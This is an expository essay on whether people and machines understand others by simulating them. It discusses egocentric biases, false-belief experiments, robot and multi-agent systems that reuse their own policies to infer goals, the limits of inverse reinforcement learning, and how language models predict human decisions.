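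Defenders of simulation can blame these errors on faulty inputs and still have a testable theory, as long as they say beforehand which inputs are wrong and how correcting them would change the prediction. Harris did this, and Short and Riggs partly did. Saxe accepts a version in which a person's beliefs about minds help to choose the inputs. This version can explain all of these errors, but it combines simulation with theory, and accepting it means giving up the claim that people can understand each other without knowing anything about minds.

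### Mistaking one's own view for someone else's

Saxe grants that simulation easily explains the curse of knowledge, the mistake of attributing one's own knowledge to people who lack it. This is one form of egocentric error, a mistake about another agent caused by wrongly attributing one's own knowledge, aims or abilities to it. Goldman and the psychologist Natalie Sebanz answered Saxe in 2005 with what they called "a different argument from error", which treats such mistakes as evidence for simulation. Goldman developed the idea in 2006. To simulate someone else, he argued, a person has to "quarantine" any of his own beliefs and desires that the other person does not share. This takes effort, so he will sometimes fail and attribute those beliefs or desires to the other person.

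Even adults make mistakes of this kind. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr, a participant followed instructions from another person, the director, to move objects around a grid. Beforehand, the participant hid an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a bag and knew that the director didn't know what it was. When the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both of them could see, participants often thought she meant the object in the bag, and some tried to move the bag. This happened even when they believed that the director thought the bag contained something else.

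Nicholas Epley, Keysar and two colleagues proposed in 2004 that people start from their own point of view and adjust it until they reach an answer that seems plausible, so they usually stop too soon. In their experiments, people's judgements of how others would see something were more egocentric under time pressure and less so when they were paid to be accurate. People also took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. Goldman's account would predict this pattern if quarantine takes time and effort.

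*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes the best-known test with adults, a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. Participants read that Vicki put her violin in a blue container and left, and that someone then moved it. Some participants learned that it was now in the red container, and others only that it was in a different one. Everyone then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. She had no reason to think the violin had moved, so knowing its new location should not have affected the estimates. But participants who knew it was in the red container thought she was less likely to look in the blue one than the other participants did.

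Birch and Bloom also reported that the bias was stronger when people could think of a reason for Vicki to look in the violin's new location. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, measured this effect again in seven experiments with large samples. They found it in the same direction but less than half as large. If their estimate is right, the original study had less than a one in three chance of detecting the effect, and a small study that does detect a small effect is likely to exaggerate it. They think the effect's importance in everyday life may need reconsidering.

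The basic bias seems to be real. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found it reliably in three experiments with 1,308 adults in total. It shifts people's estimates of where someone will look, but most adults have no trouble understanding that Vicki is mistaken.

People also project their own choices onto others. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60% of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought only 27% would agree. Short and Riggs regard this as strong evidence for simulation, since we would expect this result if people predict what others will do by asking what they would do themselves.

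### Why these errors fit both theories

Simulation predicts egocentric errors, but so do other accounts. A student predicting what others will choose could treat her own choice as a sample of one and generalize from it, without simulating anyone. The adjustment that Epley and colleagues describe also occurs in judgments that don't involve other minds. People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations, stay too close to whatever number they start from.

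Keysar's participants may not have been modelling the director at all. The word "tape" matched something they had just handled, and they may have reached for it before considering what she knew. If so, the experiment shows that people sometimes fail to consider another person's point of view, which could happen whether they normally do so by simulation or by some other method.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence from children. In the standard test, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. Most four-year-olds say that Sally will look in the basket, but three-year-olds tend to say the box, where the ball really is. Gordon took this mistake as a sign that children simulate before they have learned to adjust for what others don't know. Stich and Nichols replied that a child with an incomplete theory, who knows that people look where they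 think things are but assumes that everyone's beliefs match the facts, would also choose the box.

According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021), younger children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief test that does not require them to overcome the curse of knowledge. Younger children may therefore struggle with the standard test largely because they have trouble setting aside what they know. This fits Goldman's idea of quarantine, but a child who reasoned from a theory would also have to keep the ball's real location out of her reasoning.

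The order in which children improve is harder to explain by simulation alone. Saxe notes that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own, but take at least another year to do this with beliefs. Children have had both beliefs and desires all along, so if simulation only required them to set their own states aside, we might expect them to manage both at about the same age. A simulation theorist could say that beliefs are harder to set aside because they seem like facts, but would need independent evidence for this.

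### Keeping self and other apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that simulators make no adjustment by default. This works well when two people are in much the same situation, but it is hard to notice when they are not.

Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, uses an example from the psychologist Ian Apperly. A man stops at the gym on his way to work one Monday, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. An observer who knows about the holiday can make sense of the trip only by setting that knowledge aside. But nothing in the man's movements shows that he has forgotten, and forgetting does not feel like anything, even to him. The observer has to infer that he forgot, perhaps from the fact that people rarely drive to a gym they know is closed.

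Quarantine therefore depends on knowing what the other person is likely to know, and young children are poor at this even when they could find out by trying. Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer showed three-year-olds pairs of objects that differed only in look or only in feel, such as cups of warm and cold water. One puppet could see the chosen object but not touch it, and another could touch it but wore a blindfold. The experimenters encouraged the children to do what each puppet did, but the children's answers about what each puppet could tell were still no better than chance.

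## Artificial agents that use themselves to read others

Psychologists have to judge from people's mistakes whether people use themselves as models of others, and most of those mistakes could equally come from using a theory of how minds work. Researchers who build an artificial agent can inspect it directly. Training shapes the agent's behavior by adjusting numbers called parameters, and the researchers know which parameters the agent uses to act and which it uses to interpret others.

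### A test for simulation

If simulation means reuse, a machine simulates another agent only when it interprets that agent's behaviour with the same parameters that drive its own. Researchers could test this by changing how the machine acts and checking whether its interpretation of others changes too. For example, a robot at the dinner party might learn to walk round the table instead of squeezing behind the chairs. If it simulates, it will immediately interpret the woman's walk round the table differently, but if it uses a separate model of people, its interpretation will stay the same.

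Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, distinguishes two ways for a robot to predict another robot. It can apply a simple theory, such as that other robots keep moving in a straight line, or it can run its whole model of itself from the other robot's position. Both methods involve a simulator, but only the second is simulation in the philosophers' sense.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that predicts what agents will do without simulating them. ToMnet never acts, so it has no behaviour of its own to reuse. It learns about agents only by watching them move around an 11-by-11 grid. One part of the network summarises what an agent did in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

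In one experiment, researchers trained ToMnet on the behaviour of 120 agents. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The agents were not labelled by type, but ToMnet made suitable predictions for each type when tested on 120 new agents. For example, it predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a difference the researchers had not noticed.

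ToMnet also learned to predict actions based on false beliefs. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would return to where it had last seen the object it wanted. ToMnet has no point of view of its own to project onto others, so it can model agents that differ greatly from one another. But it has to observe many agents first, and it predicts best for the kinds it has trained on.

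### Robots that reuse their own controllers

Some years earlier, roboticists had built systems that do simulate. *Prediction of intent in robotics and multi-agent systems* (Demiris, 2007) describes HAMMER, which runs the robot's own controllers in parallel and identifies a demonstrator's action by finding the controller that predicts it best. Wolpert and colleagues' scheme works in much the same way. HAMMER meets the test for simulation because the same controllers also move the robot.

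A robot that runs many controllers at once needs a lot of information about the demonstrator. Demiris and Khadhouri (2006), in *Hierarchical attentive multiple models for execution and recognition of actions*, reduced this load by using the controllers to direct the robot's attention. The robot looks only for the information each controller would need to carry out the action, such as the position of an arm, and it can give priority to the controllers that are predicting well. According to *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* (2019), a robot using HAMMER recognised a human demonstrator's actions with an object.

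Demiris cites Blakemore and Decety on how people perceive intentions. He thinks HAMMER can predict motor intentions but not prior intentions, and that connecting motor intentions with beliefs and desires will take further theoretical work.

Winfield's robots carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings, and use it to try out actions before choosing one. In most of his experiments, they simulated themselves but used a theory to predict others. For example, one robot had to get down a corridor past five moving robots, and it assumed that each would keep its speed and direction unless something was in the way. It travelled slightly further than a robot without the simulator but avoided the near misses that the other robot had. When two robots with simulators approached each other, they passed easily in four runs out of five. In the other run, each turned into the other's path because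 it had expected the other to go straight on.

In a further experiment, the observer did simulate another robot. It watched a second robot cross a room and used its simulator to work out what it would have done itself to reach various goals. If the second robot made a detour when the direct path was clear, the observer inferred that the detour was part of the goal and made the same detour on its own turn. If an obstacle had blocked the direct path, the observer ignored the detour and went straight to the end point. This is inverse planning with the observer's own planner, which Baker and colleagues' model allows but does not require.

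### Guessing the goal behind another player's moves

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) applies simulation to agents that learn by trial and error. In the method, called Self Other-Modeling (SOM), an agent interprets another player's moves by working out which goal would have led it to make the same moves itself. This is very close to Blakemore and Decety's proposal.

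An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In SOM the policy is a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action:

P(own action) = f(situation, own goal, guess at the other's goal; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network with the same parameters, but puts itself in the other player's position and swaps the two goals:

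P(other's action) = f(situation from the other's position, guess at the other's goal, own goal; θ)

A game then goes as follows:

1. The agent starts by treating every possible goal of the other player as equally likely.
2. The other player makes a move. The agent calculates how probable its own policy would have made that move, given its current guess about the goal.
3. It adjusts the guess to make the move more probable, without changing θ. It usually makes ten small adjustments after each move.
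4. It takes the goal that now looks most likely, puts it into its own policy and chooses its next action.
5. At the end of the game, training adjusts θ according to the reward.

Suppose the other player's hidden goal is to collect orange, cyan or red coins, and that player moves left. In the same position, the agent itself would move left with probability 0.7 if its goal were cyan coins, 0.2 if it were orange and 0.1 if it were red (the numbers are invented). The agent therefore shifts its estimate of the other player's goal towards cyan. The three probabilities are the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and they come from the system that chooses the agent's own moves, so SOM passes the test for simulation.

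The second formula contains a small egocentric error. The agent enters its own real goal where the other player's guess about that goal should go. It therefore models the other player as already knowing the agent's goal, although the other player can only infer it from the agent's moves. The error probably matters most early in the game, when neither player has much evidence about the other's goal.

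Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three games in small grid worlds and compared it with four other agents. The first had no model of the other player. The next two learned to predict the other player's next move without representing a goal, one using its own policy network and the other using a separate network. The fourth knew the other player's real goal, which showed how well SOM could do if it always inferred that goal correctly.

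In the first game, two players on an 8-by-8 grid shared a reward for collecting coins of either player's secret colour, and lost some of it for collecting any other colour. SOM earned more than every other agent that did not know its partner's goal. Those other agents learned to collect their own colour, but took as many useless coins as coins their partner wanted. Two of them predicted their partner's moves and were right about half the time, but did not learn to use the predictions to choose coins.

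The second game was competitive. Each player needed certain items to complete a recipe, and there were only enough for one of them. Against each of the three agents that didn't have access to its goal, SOM won about 75 to 80% of games and lost about 15 to 20%. The agent that knew SOM's goal beat it by a wide margin.

In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other went through to a goal. SOM did better on average than the three agents that did not know their partner's goal, but its lead over the two that predicted moves was smaller. A SOM agent had to learn both roles itself before it could recognise what its partner was doing, and it took longer to identify the goal than in the other games.

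Across the three games, SOM agents identified the other player's goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if the agent kept it until the end, which excluded lucky guesses that it later abandoned. In the first two games, about 80% of the correct identifications came within the first five steps.

These results show that an agent can infer goals by reusing its own policy, and that doing so can improve its play. Whether reuse works better than a separate model that also infers goals is still unclear, because the agent with a separate network both had separate parameters and predicted moves without inferring a goal. Either difference from SOM could explain its weaker results. A fairer comparison would give that agent a list of possible goals and let it infer which one the other player had.

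Such an agent would first have to learn how goals lead to moves, though, without being told what other players want. A SOM agent learns this from its own experience, because it always knows its own goal. This may be the main practical advantage of simulation for a machine. SOM also needs no extra parameters, but its repeated adjustments made it slower to train than the agents it was compared with.

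*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that in recent work researchers mainly train a separate module to represent other agents, and describes SOM as an exception. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) still lists SOM among current ways to infer intentions, alongside methods that infer an opponent's rewards, its intermediate goals or the plans of a whole team.

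### Learning about others' beliefs from one's own

An agent can also use its own experience to learn about others without simulating them. To train ToMnet to predict agents' beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to give it examples of them, which an observer in the real world could not see. They suggested that an agent might use its own mental states as examples instead, though these could be a biased sample.

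Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, tried this with a modified version of ToMnet. Their agent has one system that plans its actions and another that predicts what an actor will do. The planner looks for a target on an 11-by-11 grid but can see only the 5-by-5 area around the agent, so it keeps beliefs about the target's location, in the form of a probability for each square. While the agent acts, the predictor learns to connect the agent's movements with its goals and beliefs. The agent then uses the predictor on others.

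This is not simulation, because the agent does not use its planner to interpret others' behaviour. If researchers changed the planner after training, the agent would act differently but its predictions about others would stay the same. Bianco and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing their approach as a form of learned association. They note that watching others does not interfere with the agent's own actions, since the two use separate systems.

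Two versions of the predictor learned to predict targets and movements, and one of them also learned to predict beliefs. Both then had to identify the target on new maps that contained it and three identical objects, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. After training on 25 maps, the version that learned about beliefs was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the other. The advantage was greater when the actor could not yet see the target and had to search for it, with scores of 58.2% and 51.1% after 15 training maps.

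Bianco and colleagues also tested the predictor on actors unlike those in its training. Some planned less thoroughly, and others moved at 0.75 to 1.25 times the usual speed. The predictor still worked fairly well, though its accuracy fell as the actors planned less thoroughly and was lower for slow actors than for fast ones. Bianco and colleagues conclude that similarity between observer and actor matters less than researchers had thought.

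The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. All the actors used the same kind of planner for the same task, with the same nine possible moves, so an actor that planned less thoroughly was more like a weaker version of the observer than a different kind of agent. The comparison also shows only that learning about beliefs helps, not that an agent's own beliefs are as good a source as other agents' beliefs, because no version was trained on the beliefs of different agents.

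### Using a trained agent to find other agents

A SOM agent starts with the other player already identified and observes each of that player's moves. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) tackle a harder problem, in which the system observes only how its surroundings change. It has to infer which changes an agent caused and what policy that agent is following, tasks they call agency detection and policy reconstruction. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it pursues, usually assumes that someone has already identified the agent and recorded its actions.

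In principle, any event could be the work of an agent; even an apple that falls off a table might have wanted to fall. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that a system can recognise agents as the parts of the world it can predict using variations on its own way of acting. They took the idea from simulation theory, citing Gordon and Goldman.

They begin by training an agent on one task. It has three networks that matter here:

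- An encoder converts what the agent sees into an internal description of the state of the world.
- A transition model predicts the next state for each action the agent could take.
- A value network estimates how much future reward each state will lead to.

This trained agent is called the prior agent, because it supplies the system's initial assumptions about what agents are like. The system that does the observing starts with a copy of the three networks. It then watches an expert, which is another agent of the same design that has learned a different task. At each step, the system encodes what it sees, predicts the result of each action, and estimates how much the expert would value that result. It treats actions with more valuable results as more probable, and combines the predictions:

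P(next state) = the sum over all actions of P(action) × P(next state | current state, action)

The system does not need to see which action the expert takes, because it considers all of them and checks the combined prediction against what happens next. Training then changes the three copied networks to reduce this total, called the loss:

loss = prediction error + 10 × indecision + 100 × change to the encoder + 1,000 × change to the transition model + 1,000 × change to the value network

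The prediction error measures how far the predicted probabilities for the next state are from the state the system then observes. Indecision is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Penalising it forces the system to commit to a guess about which action the expert is taking. Otherwise the system could give every action a similar probability and learn little about what the expert wants.

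The last three terms keep the system close to the prior agent. Each is the average squared difference between the parameters of a copied network and those of the original. In Bayesian terms, this treats other agents as less probable the more they differ from oneself.

The size of these penalties determines how far the system simulates. If they were infinitely large, the system could not change the copied networks, and would model the expert as having the same goals as the prior agent. If they were zero, the system could learn a separate model of the expert, using the prior agent only as a starting point. Kuhn and colleagues chose intermediate penalties, much as Epley and colleagues think people start from their own point of view and adjust it. The result only partly passes the test for simulation, because a different prior agent would lead to a different interpretation, but the final model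 of the expert has its own parameters.

The experiment took place on a 15-by-15 grid. The prior agent had learned to collect three pieces of food, each worth a reward of 1. The expert had learned to reach the lower-left edge, which earned it a reward of 1. Both lost 0.01 for every step. A decoy that moved at random made agency detection necessary. After watching the expert and the decoy, the system had to play the expert's game itself, using the values it had inferred.

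Over five runs combined, the system scored far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's score. It had therefore replaced the prior agent's interest in food with something like the expert's interest in the edge. Kuhn and colleagues argue that it had also implicitly detected the agent, since it learned from the expert despite the decoy.

The result shows that the method can work, but the prior agent's contribution is unknown. The experiment compared the system with a random walk and with the expert, but not with an identical system that started from random parameters. The decoy was also easy to ignore, because the steps of a random walk tend to cancel out over time, while the expert always heads for the same edge. A ball rolling steadily towards a different edge would be a harder test, because its movement is as regular as an agent's but serves no goal.

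Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The system could see the whole grid, and there was only one real agent to find, whose policy never changed. They chose a prior agent similar in structure to the expert and did not test how performance declines as the two become less alike. They also did not systematically vary the weights in the loss, so the results may depend on the values they picked. They ultimately want a system that combines its own policy with those of the agents around it and so, in a sense, cares about them, but this experiment tests only whether the system can work out what another agent is doing.

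Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, turns a similar idea into a general principle that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking to simulate that agent. Another of his principles is that the machine should keep updating its model as it gains experience. On this view, simulation gives a machine a first guess about a stranger, which learning gradually replaces. Cuzzolin bases this design proposal largely on research into how children come to understand others.

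### Agents much like themselves

Almost all these systems observed agents very similar to themselves. In SOM's games, both players could see the whole grid and had the same possible moves. To take the other player's point of view, an agent only had to change which player on the map was marked as itself. The correspondence problem, which is so difficult for observers whose bodies differ from those of the agents they watch, hardly arises in such games. Most egocentric errors about knowledge hardly arise either, because only the players' goals are hidden.

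The door game suggests how much this similarity matters. An agent that had only walked through doors would have no policy for standing on a switch, so it could not use its policy to recognise a partner doing that. SOM still worked because its agents learned both roles, but its advantage was smaller than in the other games. Raileanu and colleagues planned to test agents with different actions and rewards, and to model how other players differ from the agent itself.

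Winfield used only robots of the same type, and warns against assuming that a robot that can predict its own behaviour can also predict that of others. HAMMER is the main exception, since it recognised the actions of a human demonstrator. But the robot only had to decide which of its own actions best matched the demonstration. It could not have identified an action for which it had no controller, and it did not have to work out why the person was acting.

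Researchers could test how similar two agents need to be for simulation to work by training two observers on the same amount of experience, one that reuses its own policy to predict others and one that learns a separate model of them. They could then gradually change the observed agents' goals, knowledge, possible moves and way of making decisions. The observer that reuses its policy should do better at first, when it has seen little of the other agents. As those agents become less like the observers, the one with a separate model should start to do better at some point, and that point would show how different agents can be before simulation becomes the worse method.

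## Whether a learned system could read human intentions this way

Most of the machines that have interpreted others by self-modelling watched agents much like themselves. A robot watching the woman at the dinner table would have a harder task, since it has never been thirsty and may not have a hand. The case that it could still read her intentions this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The process by which the machine chooses its actions resembles the process by which she chooses hers.
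2. Where the two differ in what they know or in their situation, the machine can correct for the difference.
3. The internal state that would have led the machine to act as she did corresponds to an intention that a person could have.
4. The machine can therefore find her intention by working out what would have led it to act in the same way.

Two dinner guests can usually rely on the first and third premises without thinking about them, but any of the three may fail when a machine infers a person's intentions.

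### Body, aims, ability and computation

A machine with wheels and a gripper would not get a sensible answer by feeding the woman's reach into its own controllers. It can still plan for a body unlike its own if it contains a description of that body, as Qian and colleagues' model did when it planned reaches for a simulated skeleton. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes GenEA, a model of how people interpret physical plans. In one task, participants saw an arrangement of blocks before and after an agent had moved them, and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken. GenEA's inferences about goals and actions correlated with people's at 0.88, significantly better than the alternatives, which included simple rules of thumb. So a program with no body can reach much the same conclusions as people do. But the more a machine relies on a description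 of someone else's body, the less it uses itself as the model.

Differences in aims are harder to overcome because they threaten the third premise. In Raileanu and colleagues' coin game, each agent could work out its partner's goal by trying the goals on a short list that both players shared. A robot that has only fetched and carried things has nothing like thirst on its list. It would try the aims it does have, and might conclude that the woman was clearing the table. An engineer could tell the robot to treat a low battery as equivalent to thirst, but that link would come from the engineer's knowledge of people.

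A difference in ability can make a mistake look intentional. Suppose a strong chess program analyzes a game in which a beginner loses her queen to an obvious trap. The program would play that move only if its goal were to lose the queen, so if it used itself as the model, it would infer that she wanted to lose it.

People also compute their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people depart from rationality systematically. They are inconsistent over time, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, forget things, and plan only a little way ahead. An observer who treats these departures as random slips will expect them to cancel out, and they don't. If the woman means to stop at two glasses but has a third every Friday, watching her for a year will make the observer more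 certain that she wanted the third glass.

Differences in knowledge are, in principle, the easiest to correct, because the robot only has to leave out what the woman doesn't know, such as the fact that the wine is corked.

### The cost of assuming that people are equally reliable

The formula that Baker and colleagues used for inverse planning shows how much a difference in reliability matters. Suppose there are two glasses on the table, one of red wine and one of white. The machine does not know which the woman prefers, but it knows that her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. As before, β measures how reliably someone picks the better option:

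P(she takes her favourite) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1)

P(she takes the other) = 1 / (exp(β) + 1)

She takes the red, which is evidence that she prefers red. The strength of that evidence is the first probability divided by the second, which is exp(β). Her choice counts 2.7 to 1 in favour of red if β is 1, and 148 to 1 if β is 5.

Suppose her β is really 1. She then takes the wine she likes less about 27% of the time, perhaps because it is nearer or because she is listening to someone. A machine with a β of 5 makes that mistake in fewer than 1% of its own choices. If it assumes that she is as reliable as it is, and starts with even odds on which wine she prefers, then after seeing one choice it assigns a probability of more than 99% to her preferring the wine she took, when the correct probability is only 73%.

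The error is worse when the machine already has useful information about the woman. Suppose the host has told it that she hardly ever likes red, which makes the odds 20 to 1 against her preferring it. If she then takes the red once, the probability that she prefers it rises to 12% with the correct β, but to 88% with the machine's own β. The machine's β makes picking up the wrong glass so unlikely that a single choice outweighs the good information from the host.

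Watching for longer lets the machine learn which wine she prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it. If red is her favourite, she will take it on about 73% of evenings. A machine with a β of 5 would itself choose red that often only if red were worth 0.2 more than white, so it will infer that she hardly cares, and may let the red run out to save a short trip to the shop.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix intentions

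The machine could try to learn how the woman makes decisions at the same time as it learns what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour cannot settle both. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes:

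planner(reward) = policy

An observer sees only the policy, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose that the woman always drinks when her glass is full and always asks for more when it is empty. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- She is rational and wants to do these things. Each of them has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and she picks whatever has the highest reward.
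- She is perversely irrational and wants the opposite. Each of the things she does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and she picks whatever has the lowest.
- She wants nothing in particular. Every action has a reward of 0, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards were.

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the woman would do in every situation, and all three explanations predict the same behaviour. Any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce that behaviour. This is also a problem for the third premise, because a machine could find an internal state that predicts her behaviour perfectly but that no one would recognise as her intention.

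The obvious reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue as follows:

1. A program that contains the planner and the reward needs very little extra code to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
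2. Short pieces of code can turn the policy into any of the three explanations above, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person has the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward, also takes very little code. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.
4. A sensible explanation is probably not among the simplest, because it has to say how much of each choice is due to bias.

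To illustrate the last step, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the strength of this bias, not just its existence, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest code, but they would need to know the answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture. They support it partly by noting that people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

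People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. Simulation supplies one, because an observer who uses his own planner to interpret the woman assumes that her planner is like his. Once he has fixed the planner, he can infer a good deal about her reward from her behaviour. This is an advantage of self-modelling, but his inference can be no better than the assumption that she decides as he does.

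### How wrong the assumption can be

Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes a similar assumption, either that people always choose the best action or that they choose better actions more often, as in the wine example. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how far a person can depart from these assumptions before the inferred reward becomes misleading. With unlimited data, they found the following:

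| What the observer assumes | What the observer can get wrong |
|---|---|
| The person always takes the best action | Nothing |
| The person chooses by the formula with β, and the observer wants to know the best course of action | The pattern of mistakes, if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation |
| The person chooses by the formula with β, and the observer wants to rank all courses of action | Only the value of β |

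The last row explains why the machine in the wine example eventually ranked red above white despite using the wrong β. The row above it is more encouraging because it allows for many kinds of human error. But it doesn't cover a bias strong enough to make someone usually choose the worse action, as with the third glass every Friday.

None of the standard methods is robust to errors about how much the person cares about the future, or about what happens when the person acts. Suppose the woman gives little thought to tomorrow. A machine that gives tomorrow as much weight as tonight may infer from her third glass that she doesn't mind headaches. Or suppose she presses a switch to turn on the garden lights, and the machine knows the switch controls the fountain. If the machine assumes she knows this too, it will infer that she wanted the fountain on. People make the same kind of egocentric error.

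Skalse and Abate use a very strict standard in these results, counting the inference as a failure unless the inferred reward has exactly the same best policies, or exactly the same ranking of policies, as the true one. They expect a nearly right assumption to give a nearly right reward, but they left that question for later work. The results therefore do not show that inverse reinforcement learning fails in practice, though they do show which mistakes about people a designer should worry about most.

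A good fit to the data would not reveal the problem either. If a person sometimes takes every available action, there is always some reward function that makes the formula with β match their behaviour exactly. A machine that used its own planner in the same way, with no limit on the aims it could consider, would always find an aim that would have made it act as the woman did. With a short list of aims, the problem would sometimes be visible because no aim on the list would fit.

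### Language models as a hard case

The machine discussed so far has aims of its own to draw on. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns mainly by predicting human writing, which describes in great detail what people want and what they do about it. A language model might therefore learn to predict people from many examples, without drawing on any aims of its own, much as Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet learned to predict its agents.

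A language model is also harder to test for simulation, because it uses the same parameters to act and to interpret others whether or not it simulates them. Researchers would have to change the model's own preferences by further training and see whether its predictions about people change in the same direction.

Some older experiments are suggestive. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and earlier, using records of people's choices between gambles. A typical problem offers either $5 for certain or an even chance of winning $10. On the simplest theory, the rational choice is the option with the higher expected value, the average amount it would pay over many tries.

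When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choice, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose as if it were a participant, its own choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rational choice. Its predictions about people closely resembled its own choices, which would happen if it used itself as the model, but also if it applied a theory that people are rational. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to what humans had chosen. So GPT-4o could at least adjust its predictions to the kind of decision-maker it was asked about.

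In a second task, the models inferred what a person liked from the person's choice among several sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.97. People also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, so the models seem to make the same mistake. This makes human approval a poor check on a machine's reading of intentions, because a human judge can make the same mistake as the machine.

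In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to make language models simulate. Their method, SimToM, first prompts the model to identify which events in a story a character knows about. A second prompt gives the model only those events and has it answer what the character believes or will do. On false-belief questions from the ToMI set, GPT-4 answered 25.5% correctly without help, 74.25% when it reasoned step by step, and 87.75% with SimToM. In a comparison using GPT-3.5, combining both steps in a single prompt worked much less well. On another set of questions, which GPT-4 had helped to write, SimToM made almost no difference to GPT-4's results.

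SimToM implements Goldman's quarantine literally, by deleting whatever the character doesn't know. It therefore supports the second premise, that a machine can correct for differences in knowledge. It provides little evidence about the first, because its questions are about where someone will look for an object or what she thinks is in a cup, and almost any way of making decisions would give the same answer.

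Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, came closer to separating intention reading from simulation. They tested 37 models that process both images and text on two kinds of question. One asked about people's intentions in ambiguous everyday scenes. The other showed a few cans and a doll, and asked how the cans would look from the doll's position. All 37 models did better than chance on intentions, and the best came close to human accuracy. None did better than chance on the doll's view, and models' scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated.

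Gao and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to read intentions without being able to simulate. It seems likely that the models had learned to read intentions, but they may also have been able to simulate in some ways. Imagining how cans look from the other side of a table is a special skill, and a person who was bad at it could still imagine being thirsty. The everyday scenes may also have resembled pictures in the models' training data more than the cans did.

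### How current models decide, and how they predict people

Newer models still differ from people in how they choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before they answer maximise their expected gains by default. They show little of the human aversion to losses, and they take probabilities at face value, whereas people tend to distort them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that language models discount future rewards more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles. If such a model assumed that people choose as it does, it would make two of the errors discussed above. It would overestimate how consistently people choose, which would mainly make it overconfident. Its error about how they discount future rewards would be more serious, since Skalse and Abate found that no standard method is robust to it.

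More advanced models do not always respond more like people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models many experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people did, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs.

Even where a model chooses like a person, the process may be different. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models can pick up a bias from text that describes people showing it, even when the text explicitly calls it a bias. A model that avoids losses because it learned from descriptions of people doing so matches their choices in familiar cases. There is less reason to expect a match in a new case, where the human process would lead to a choice that nobody has written about.

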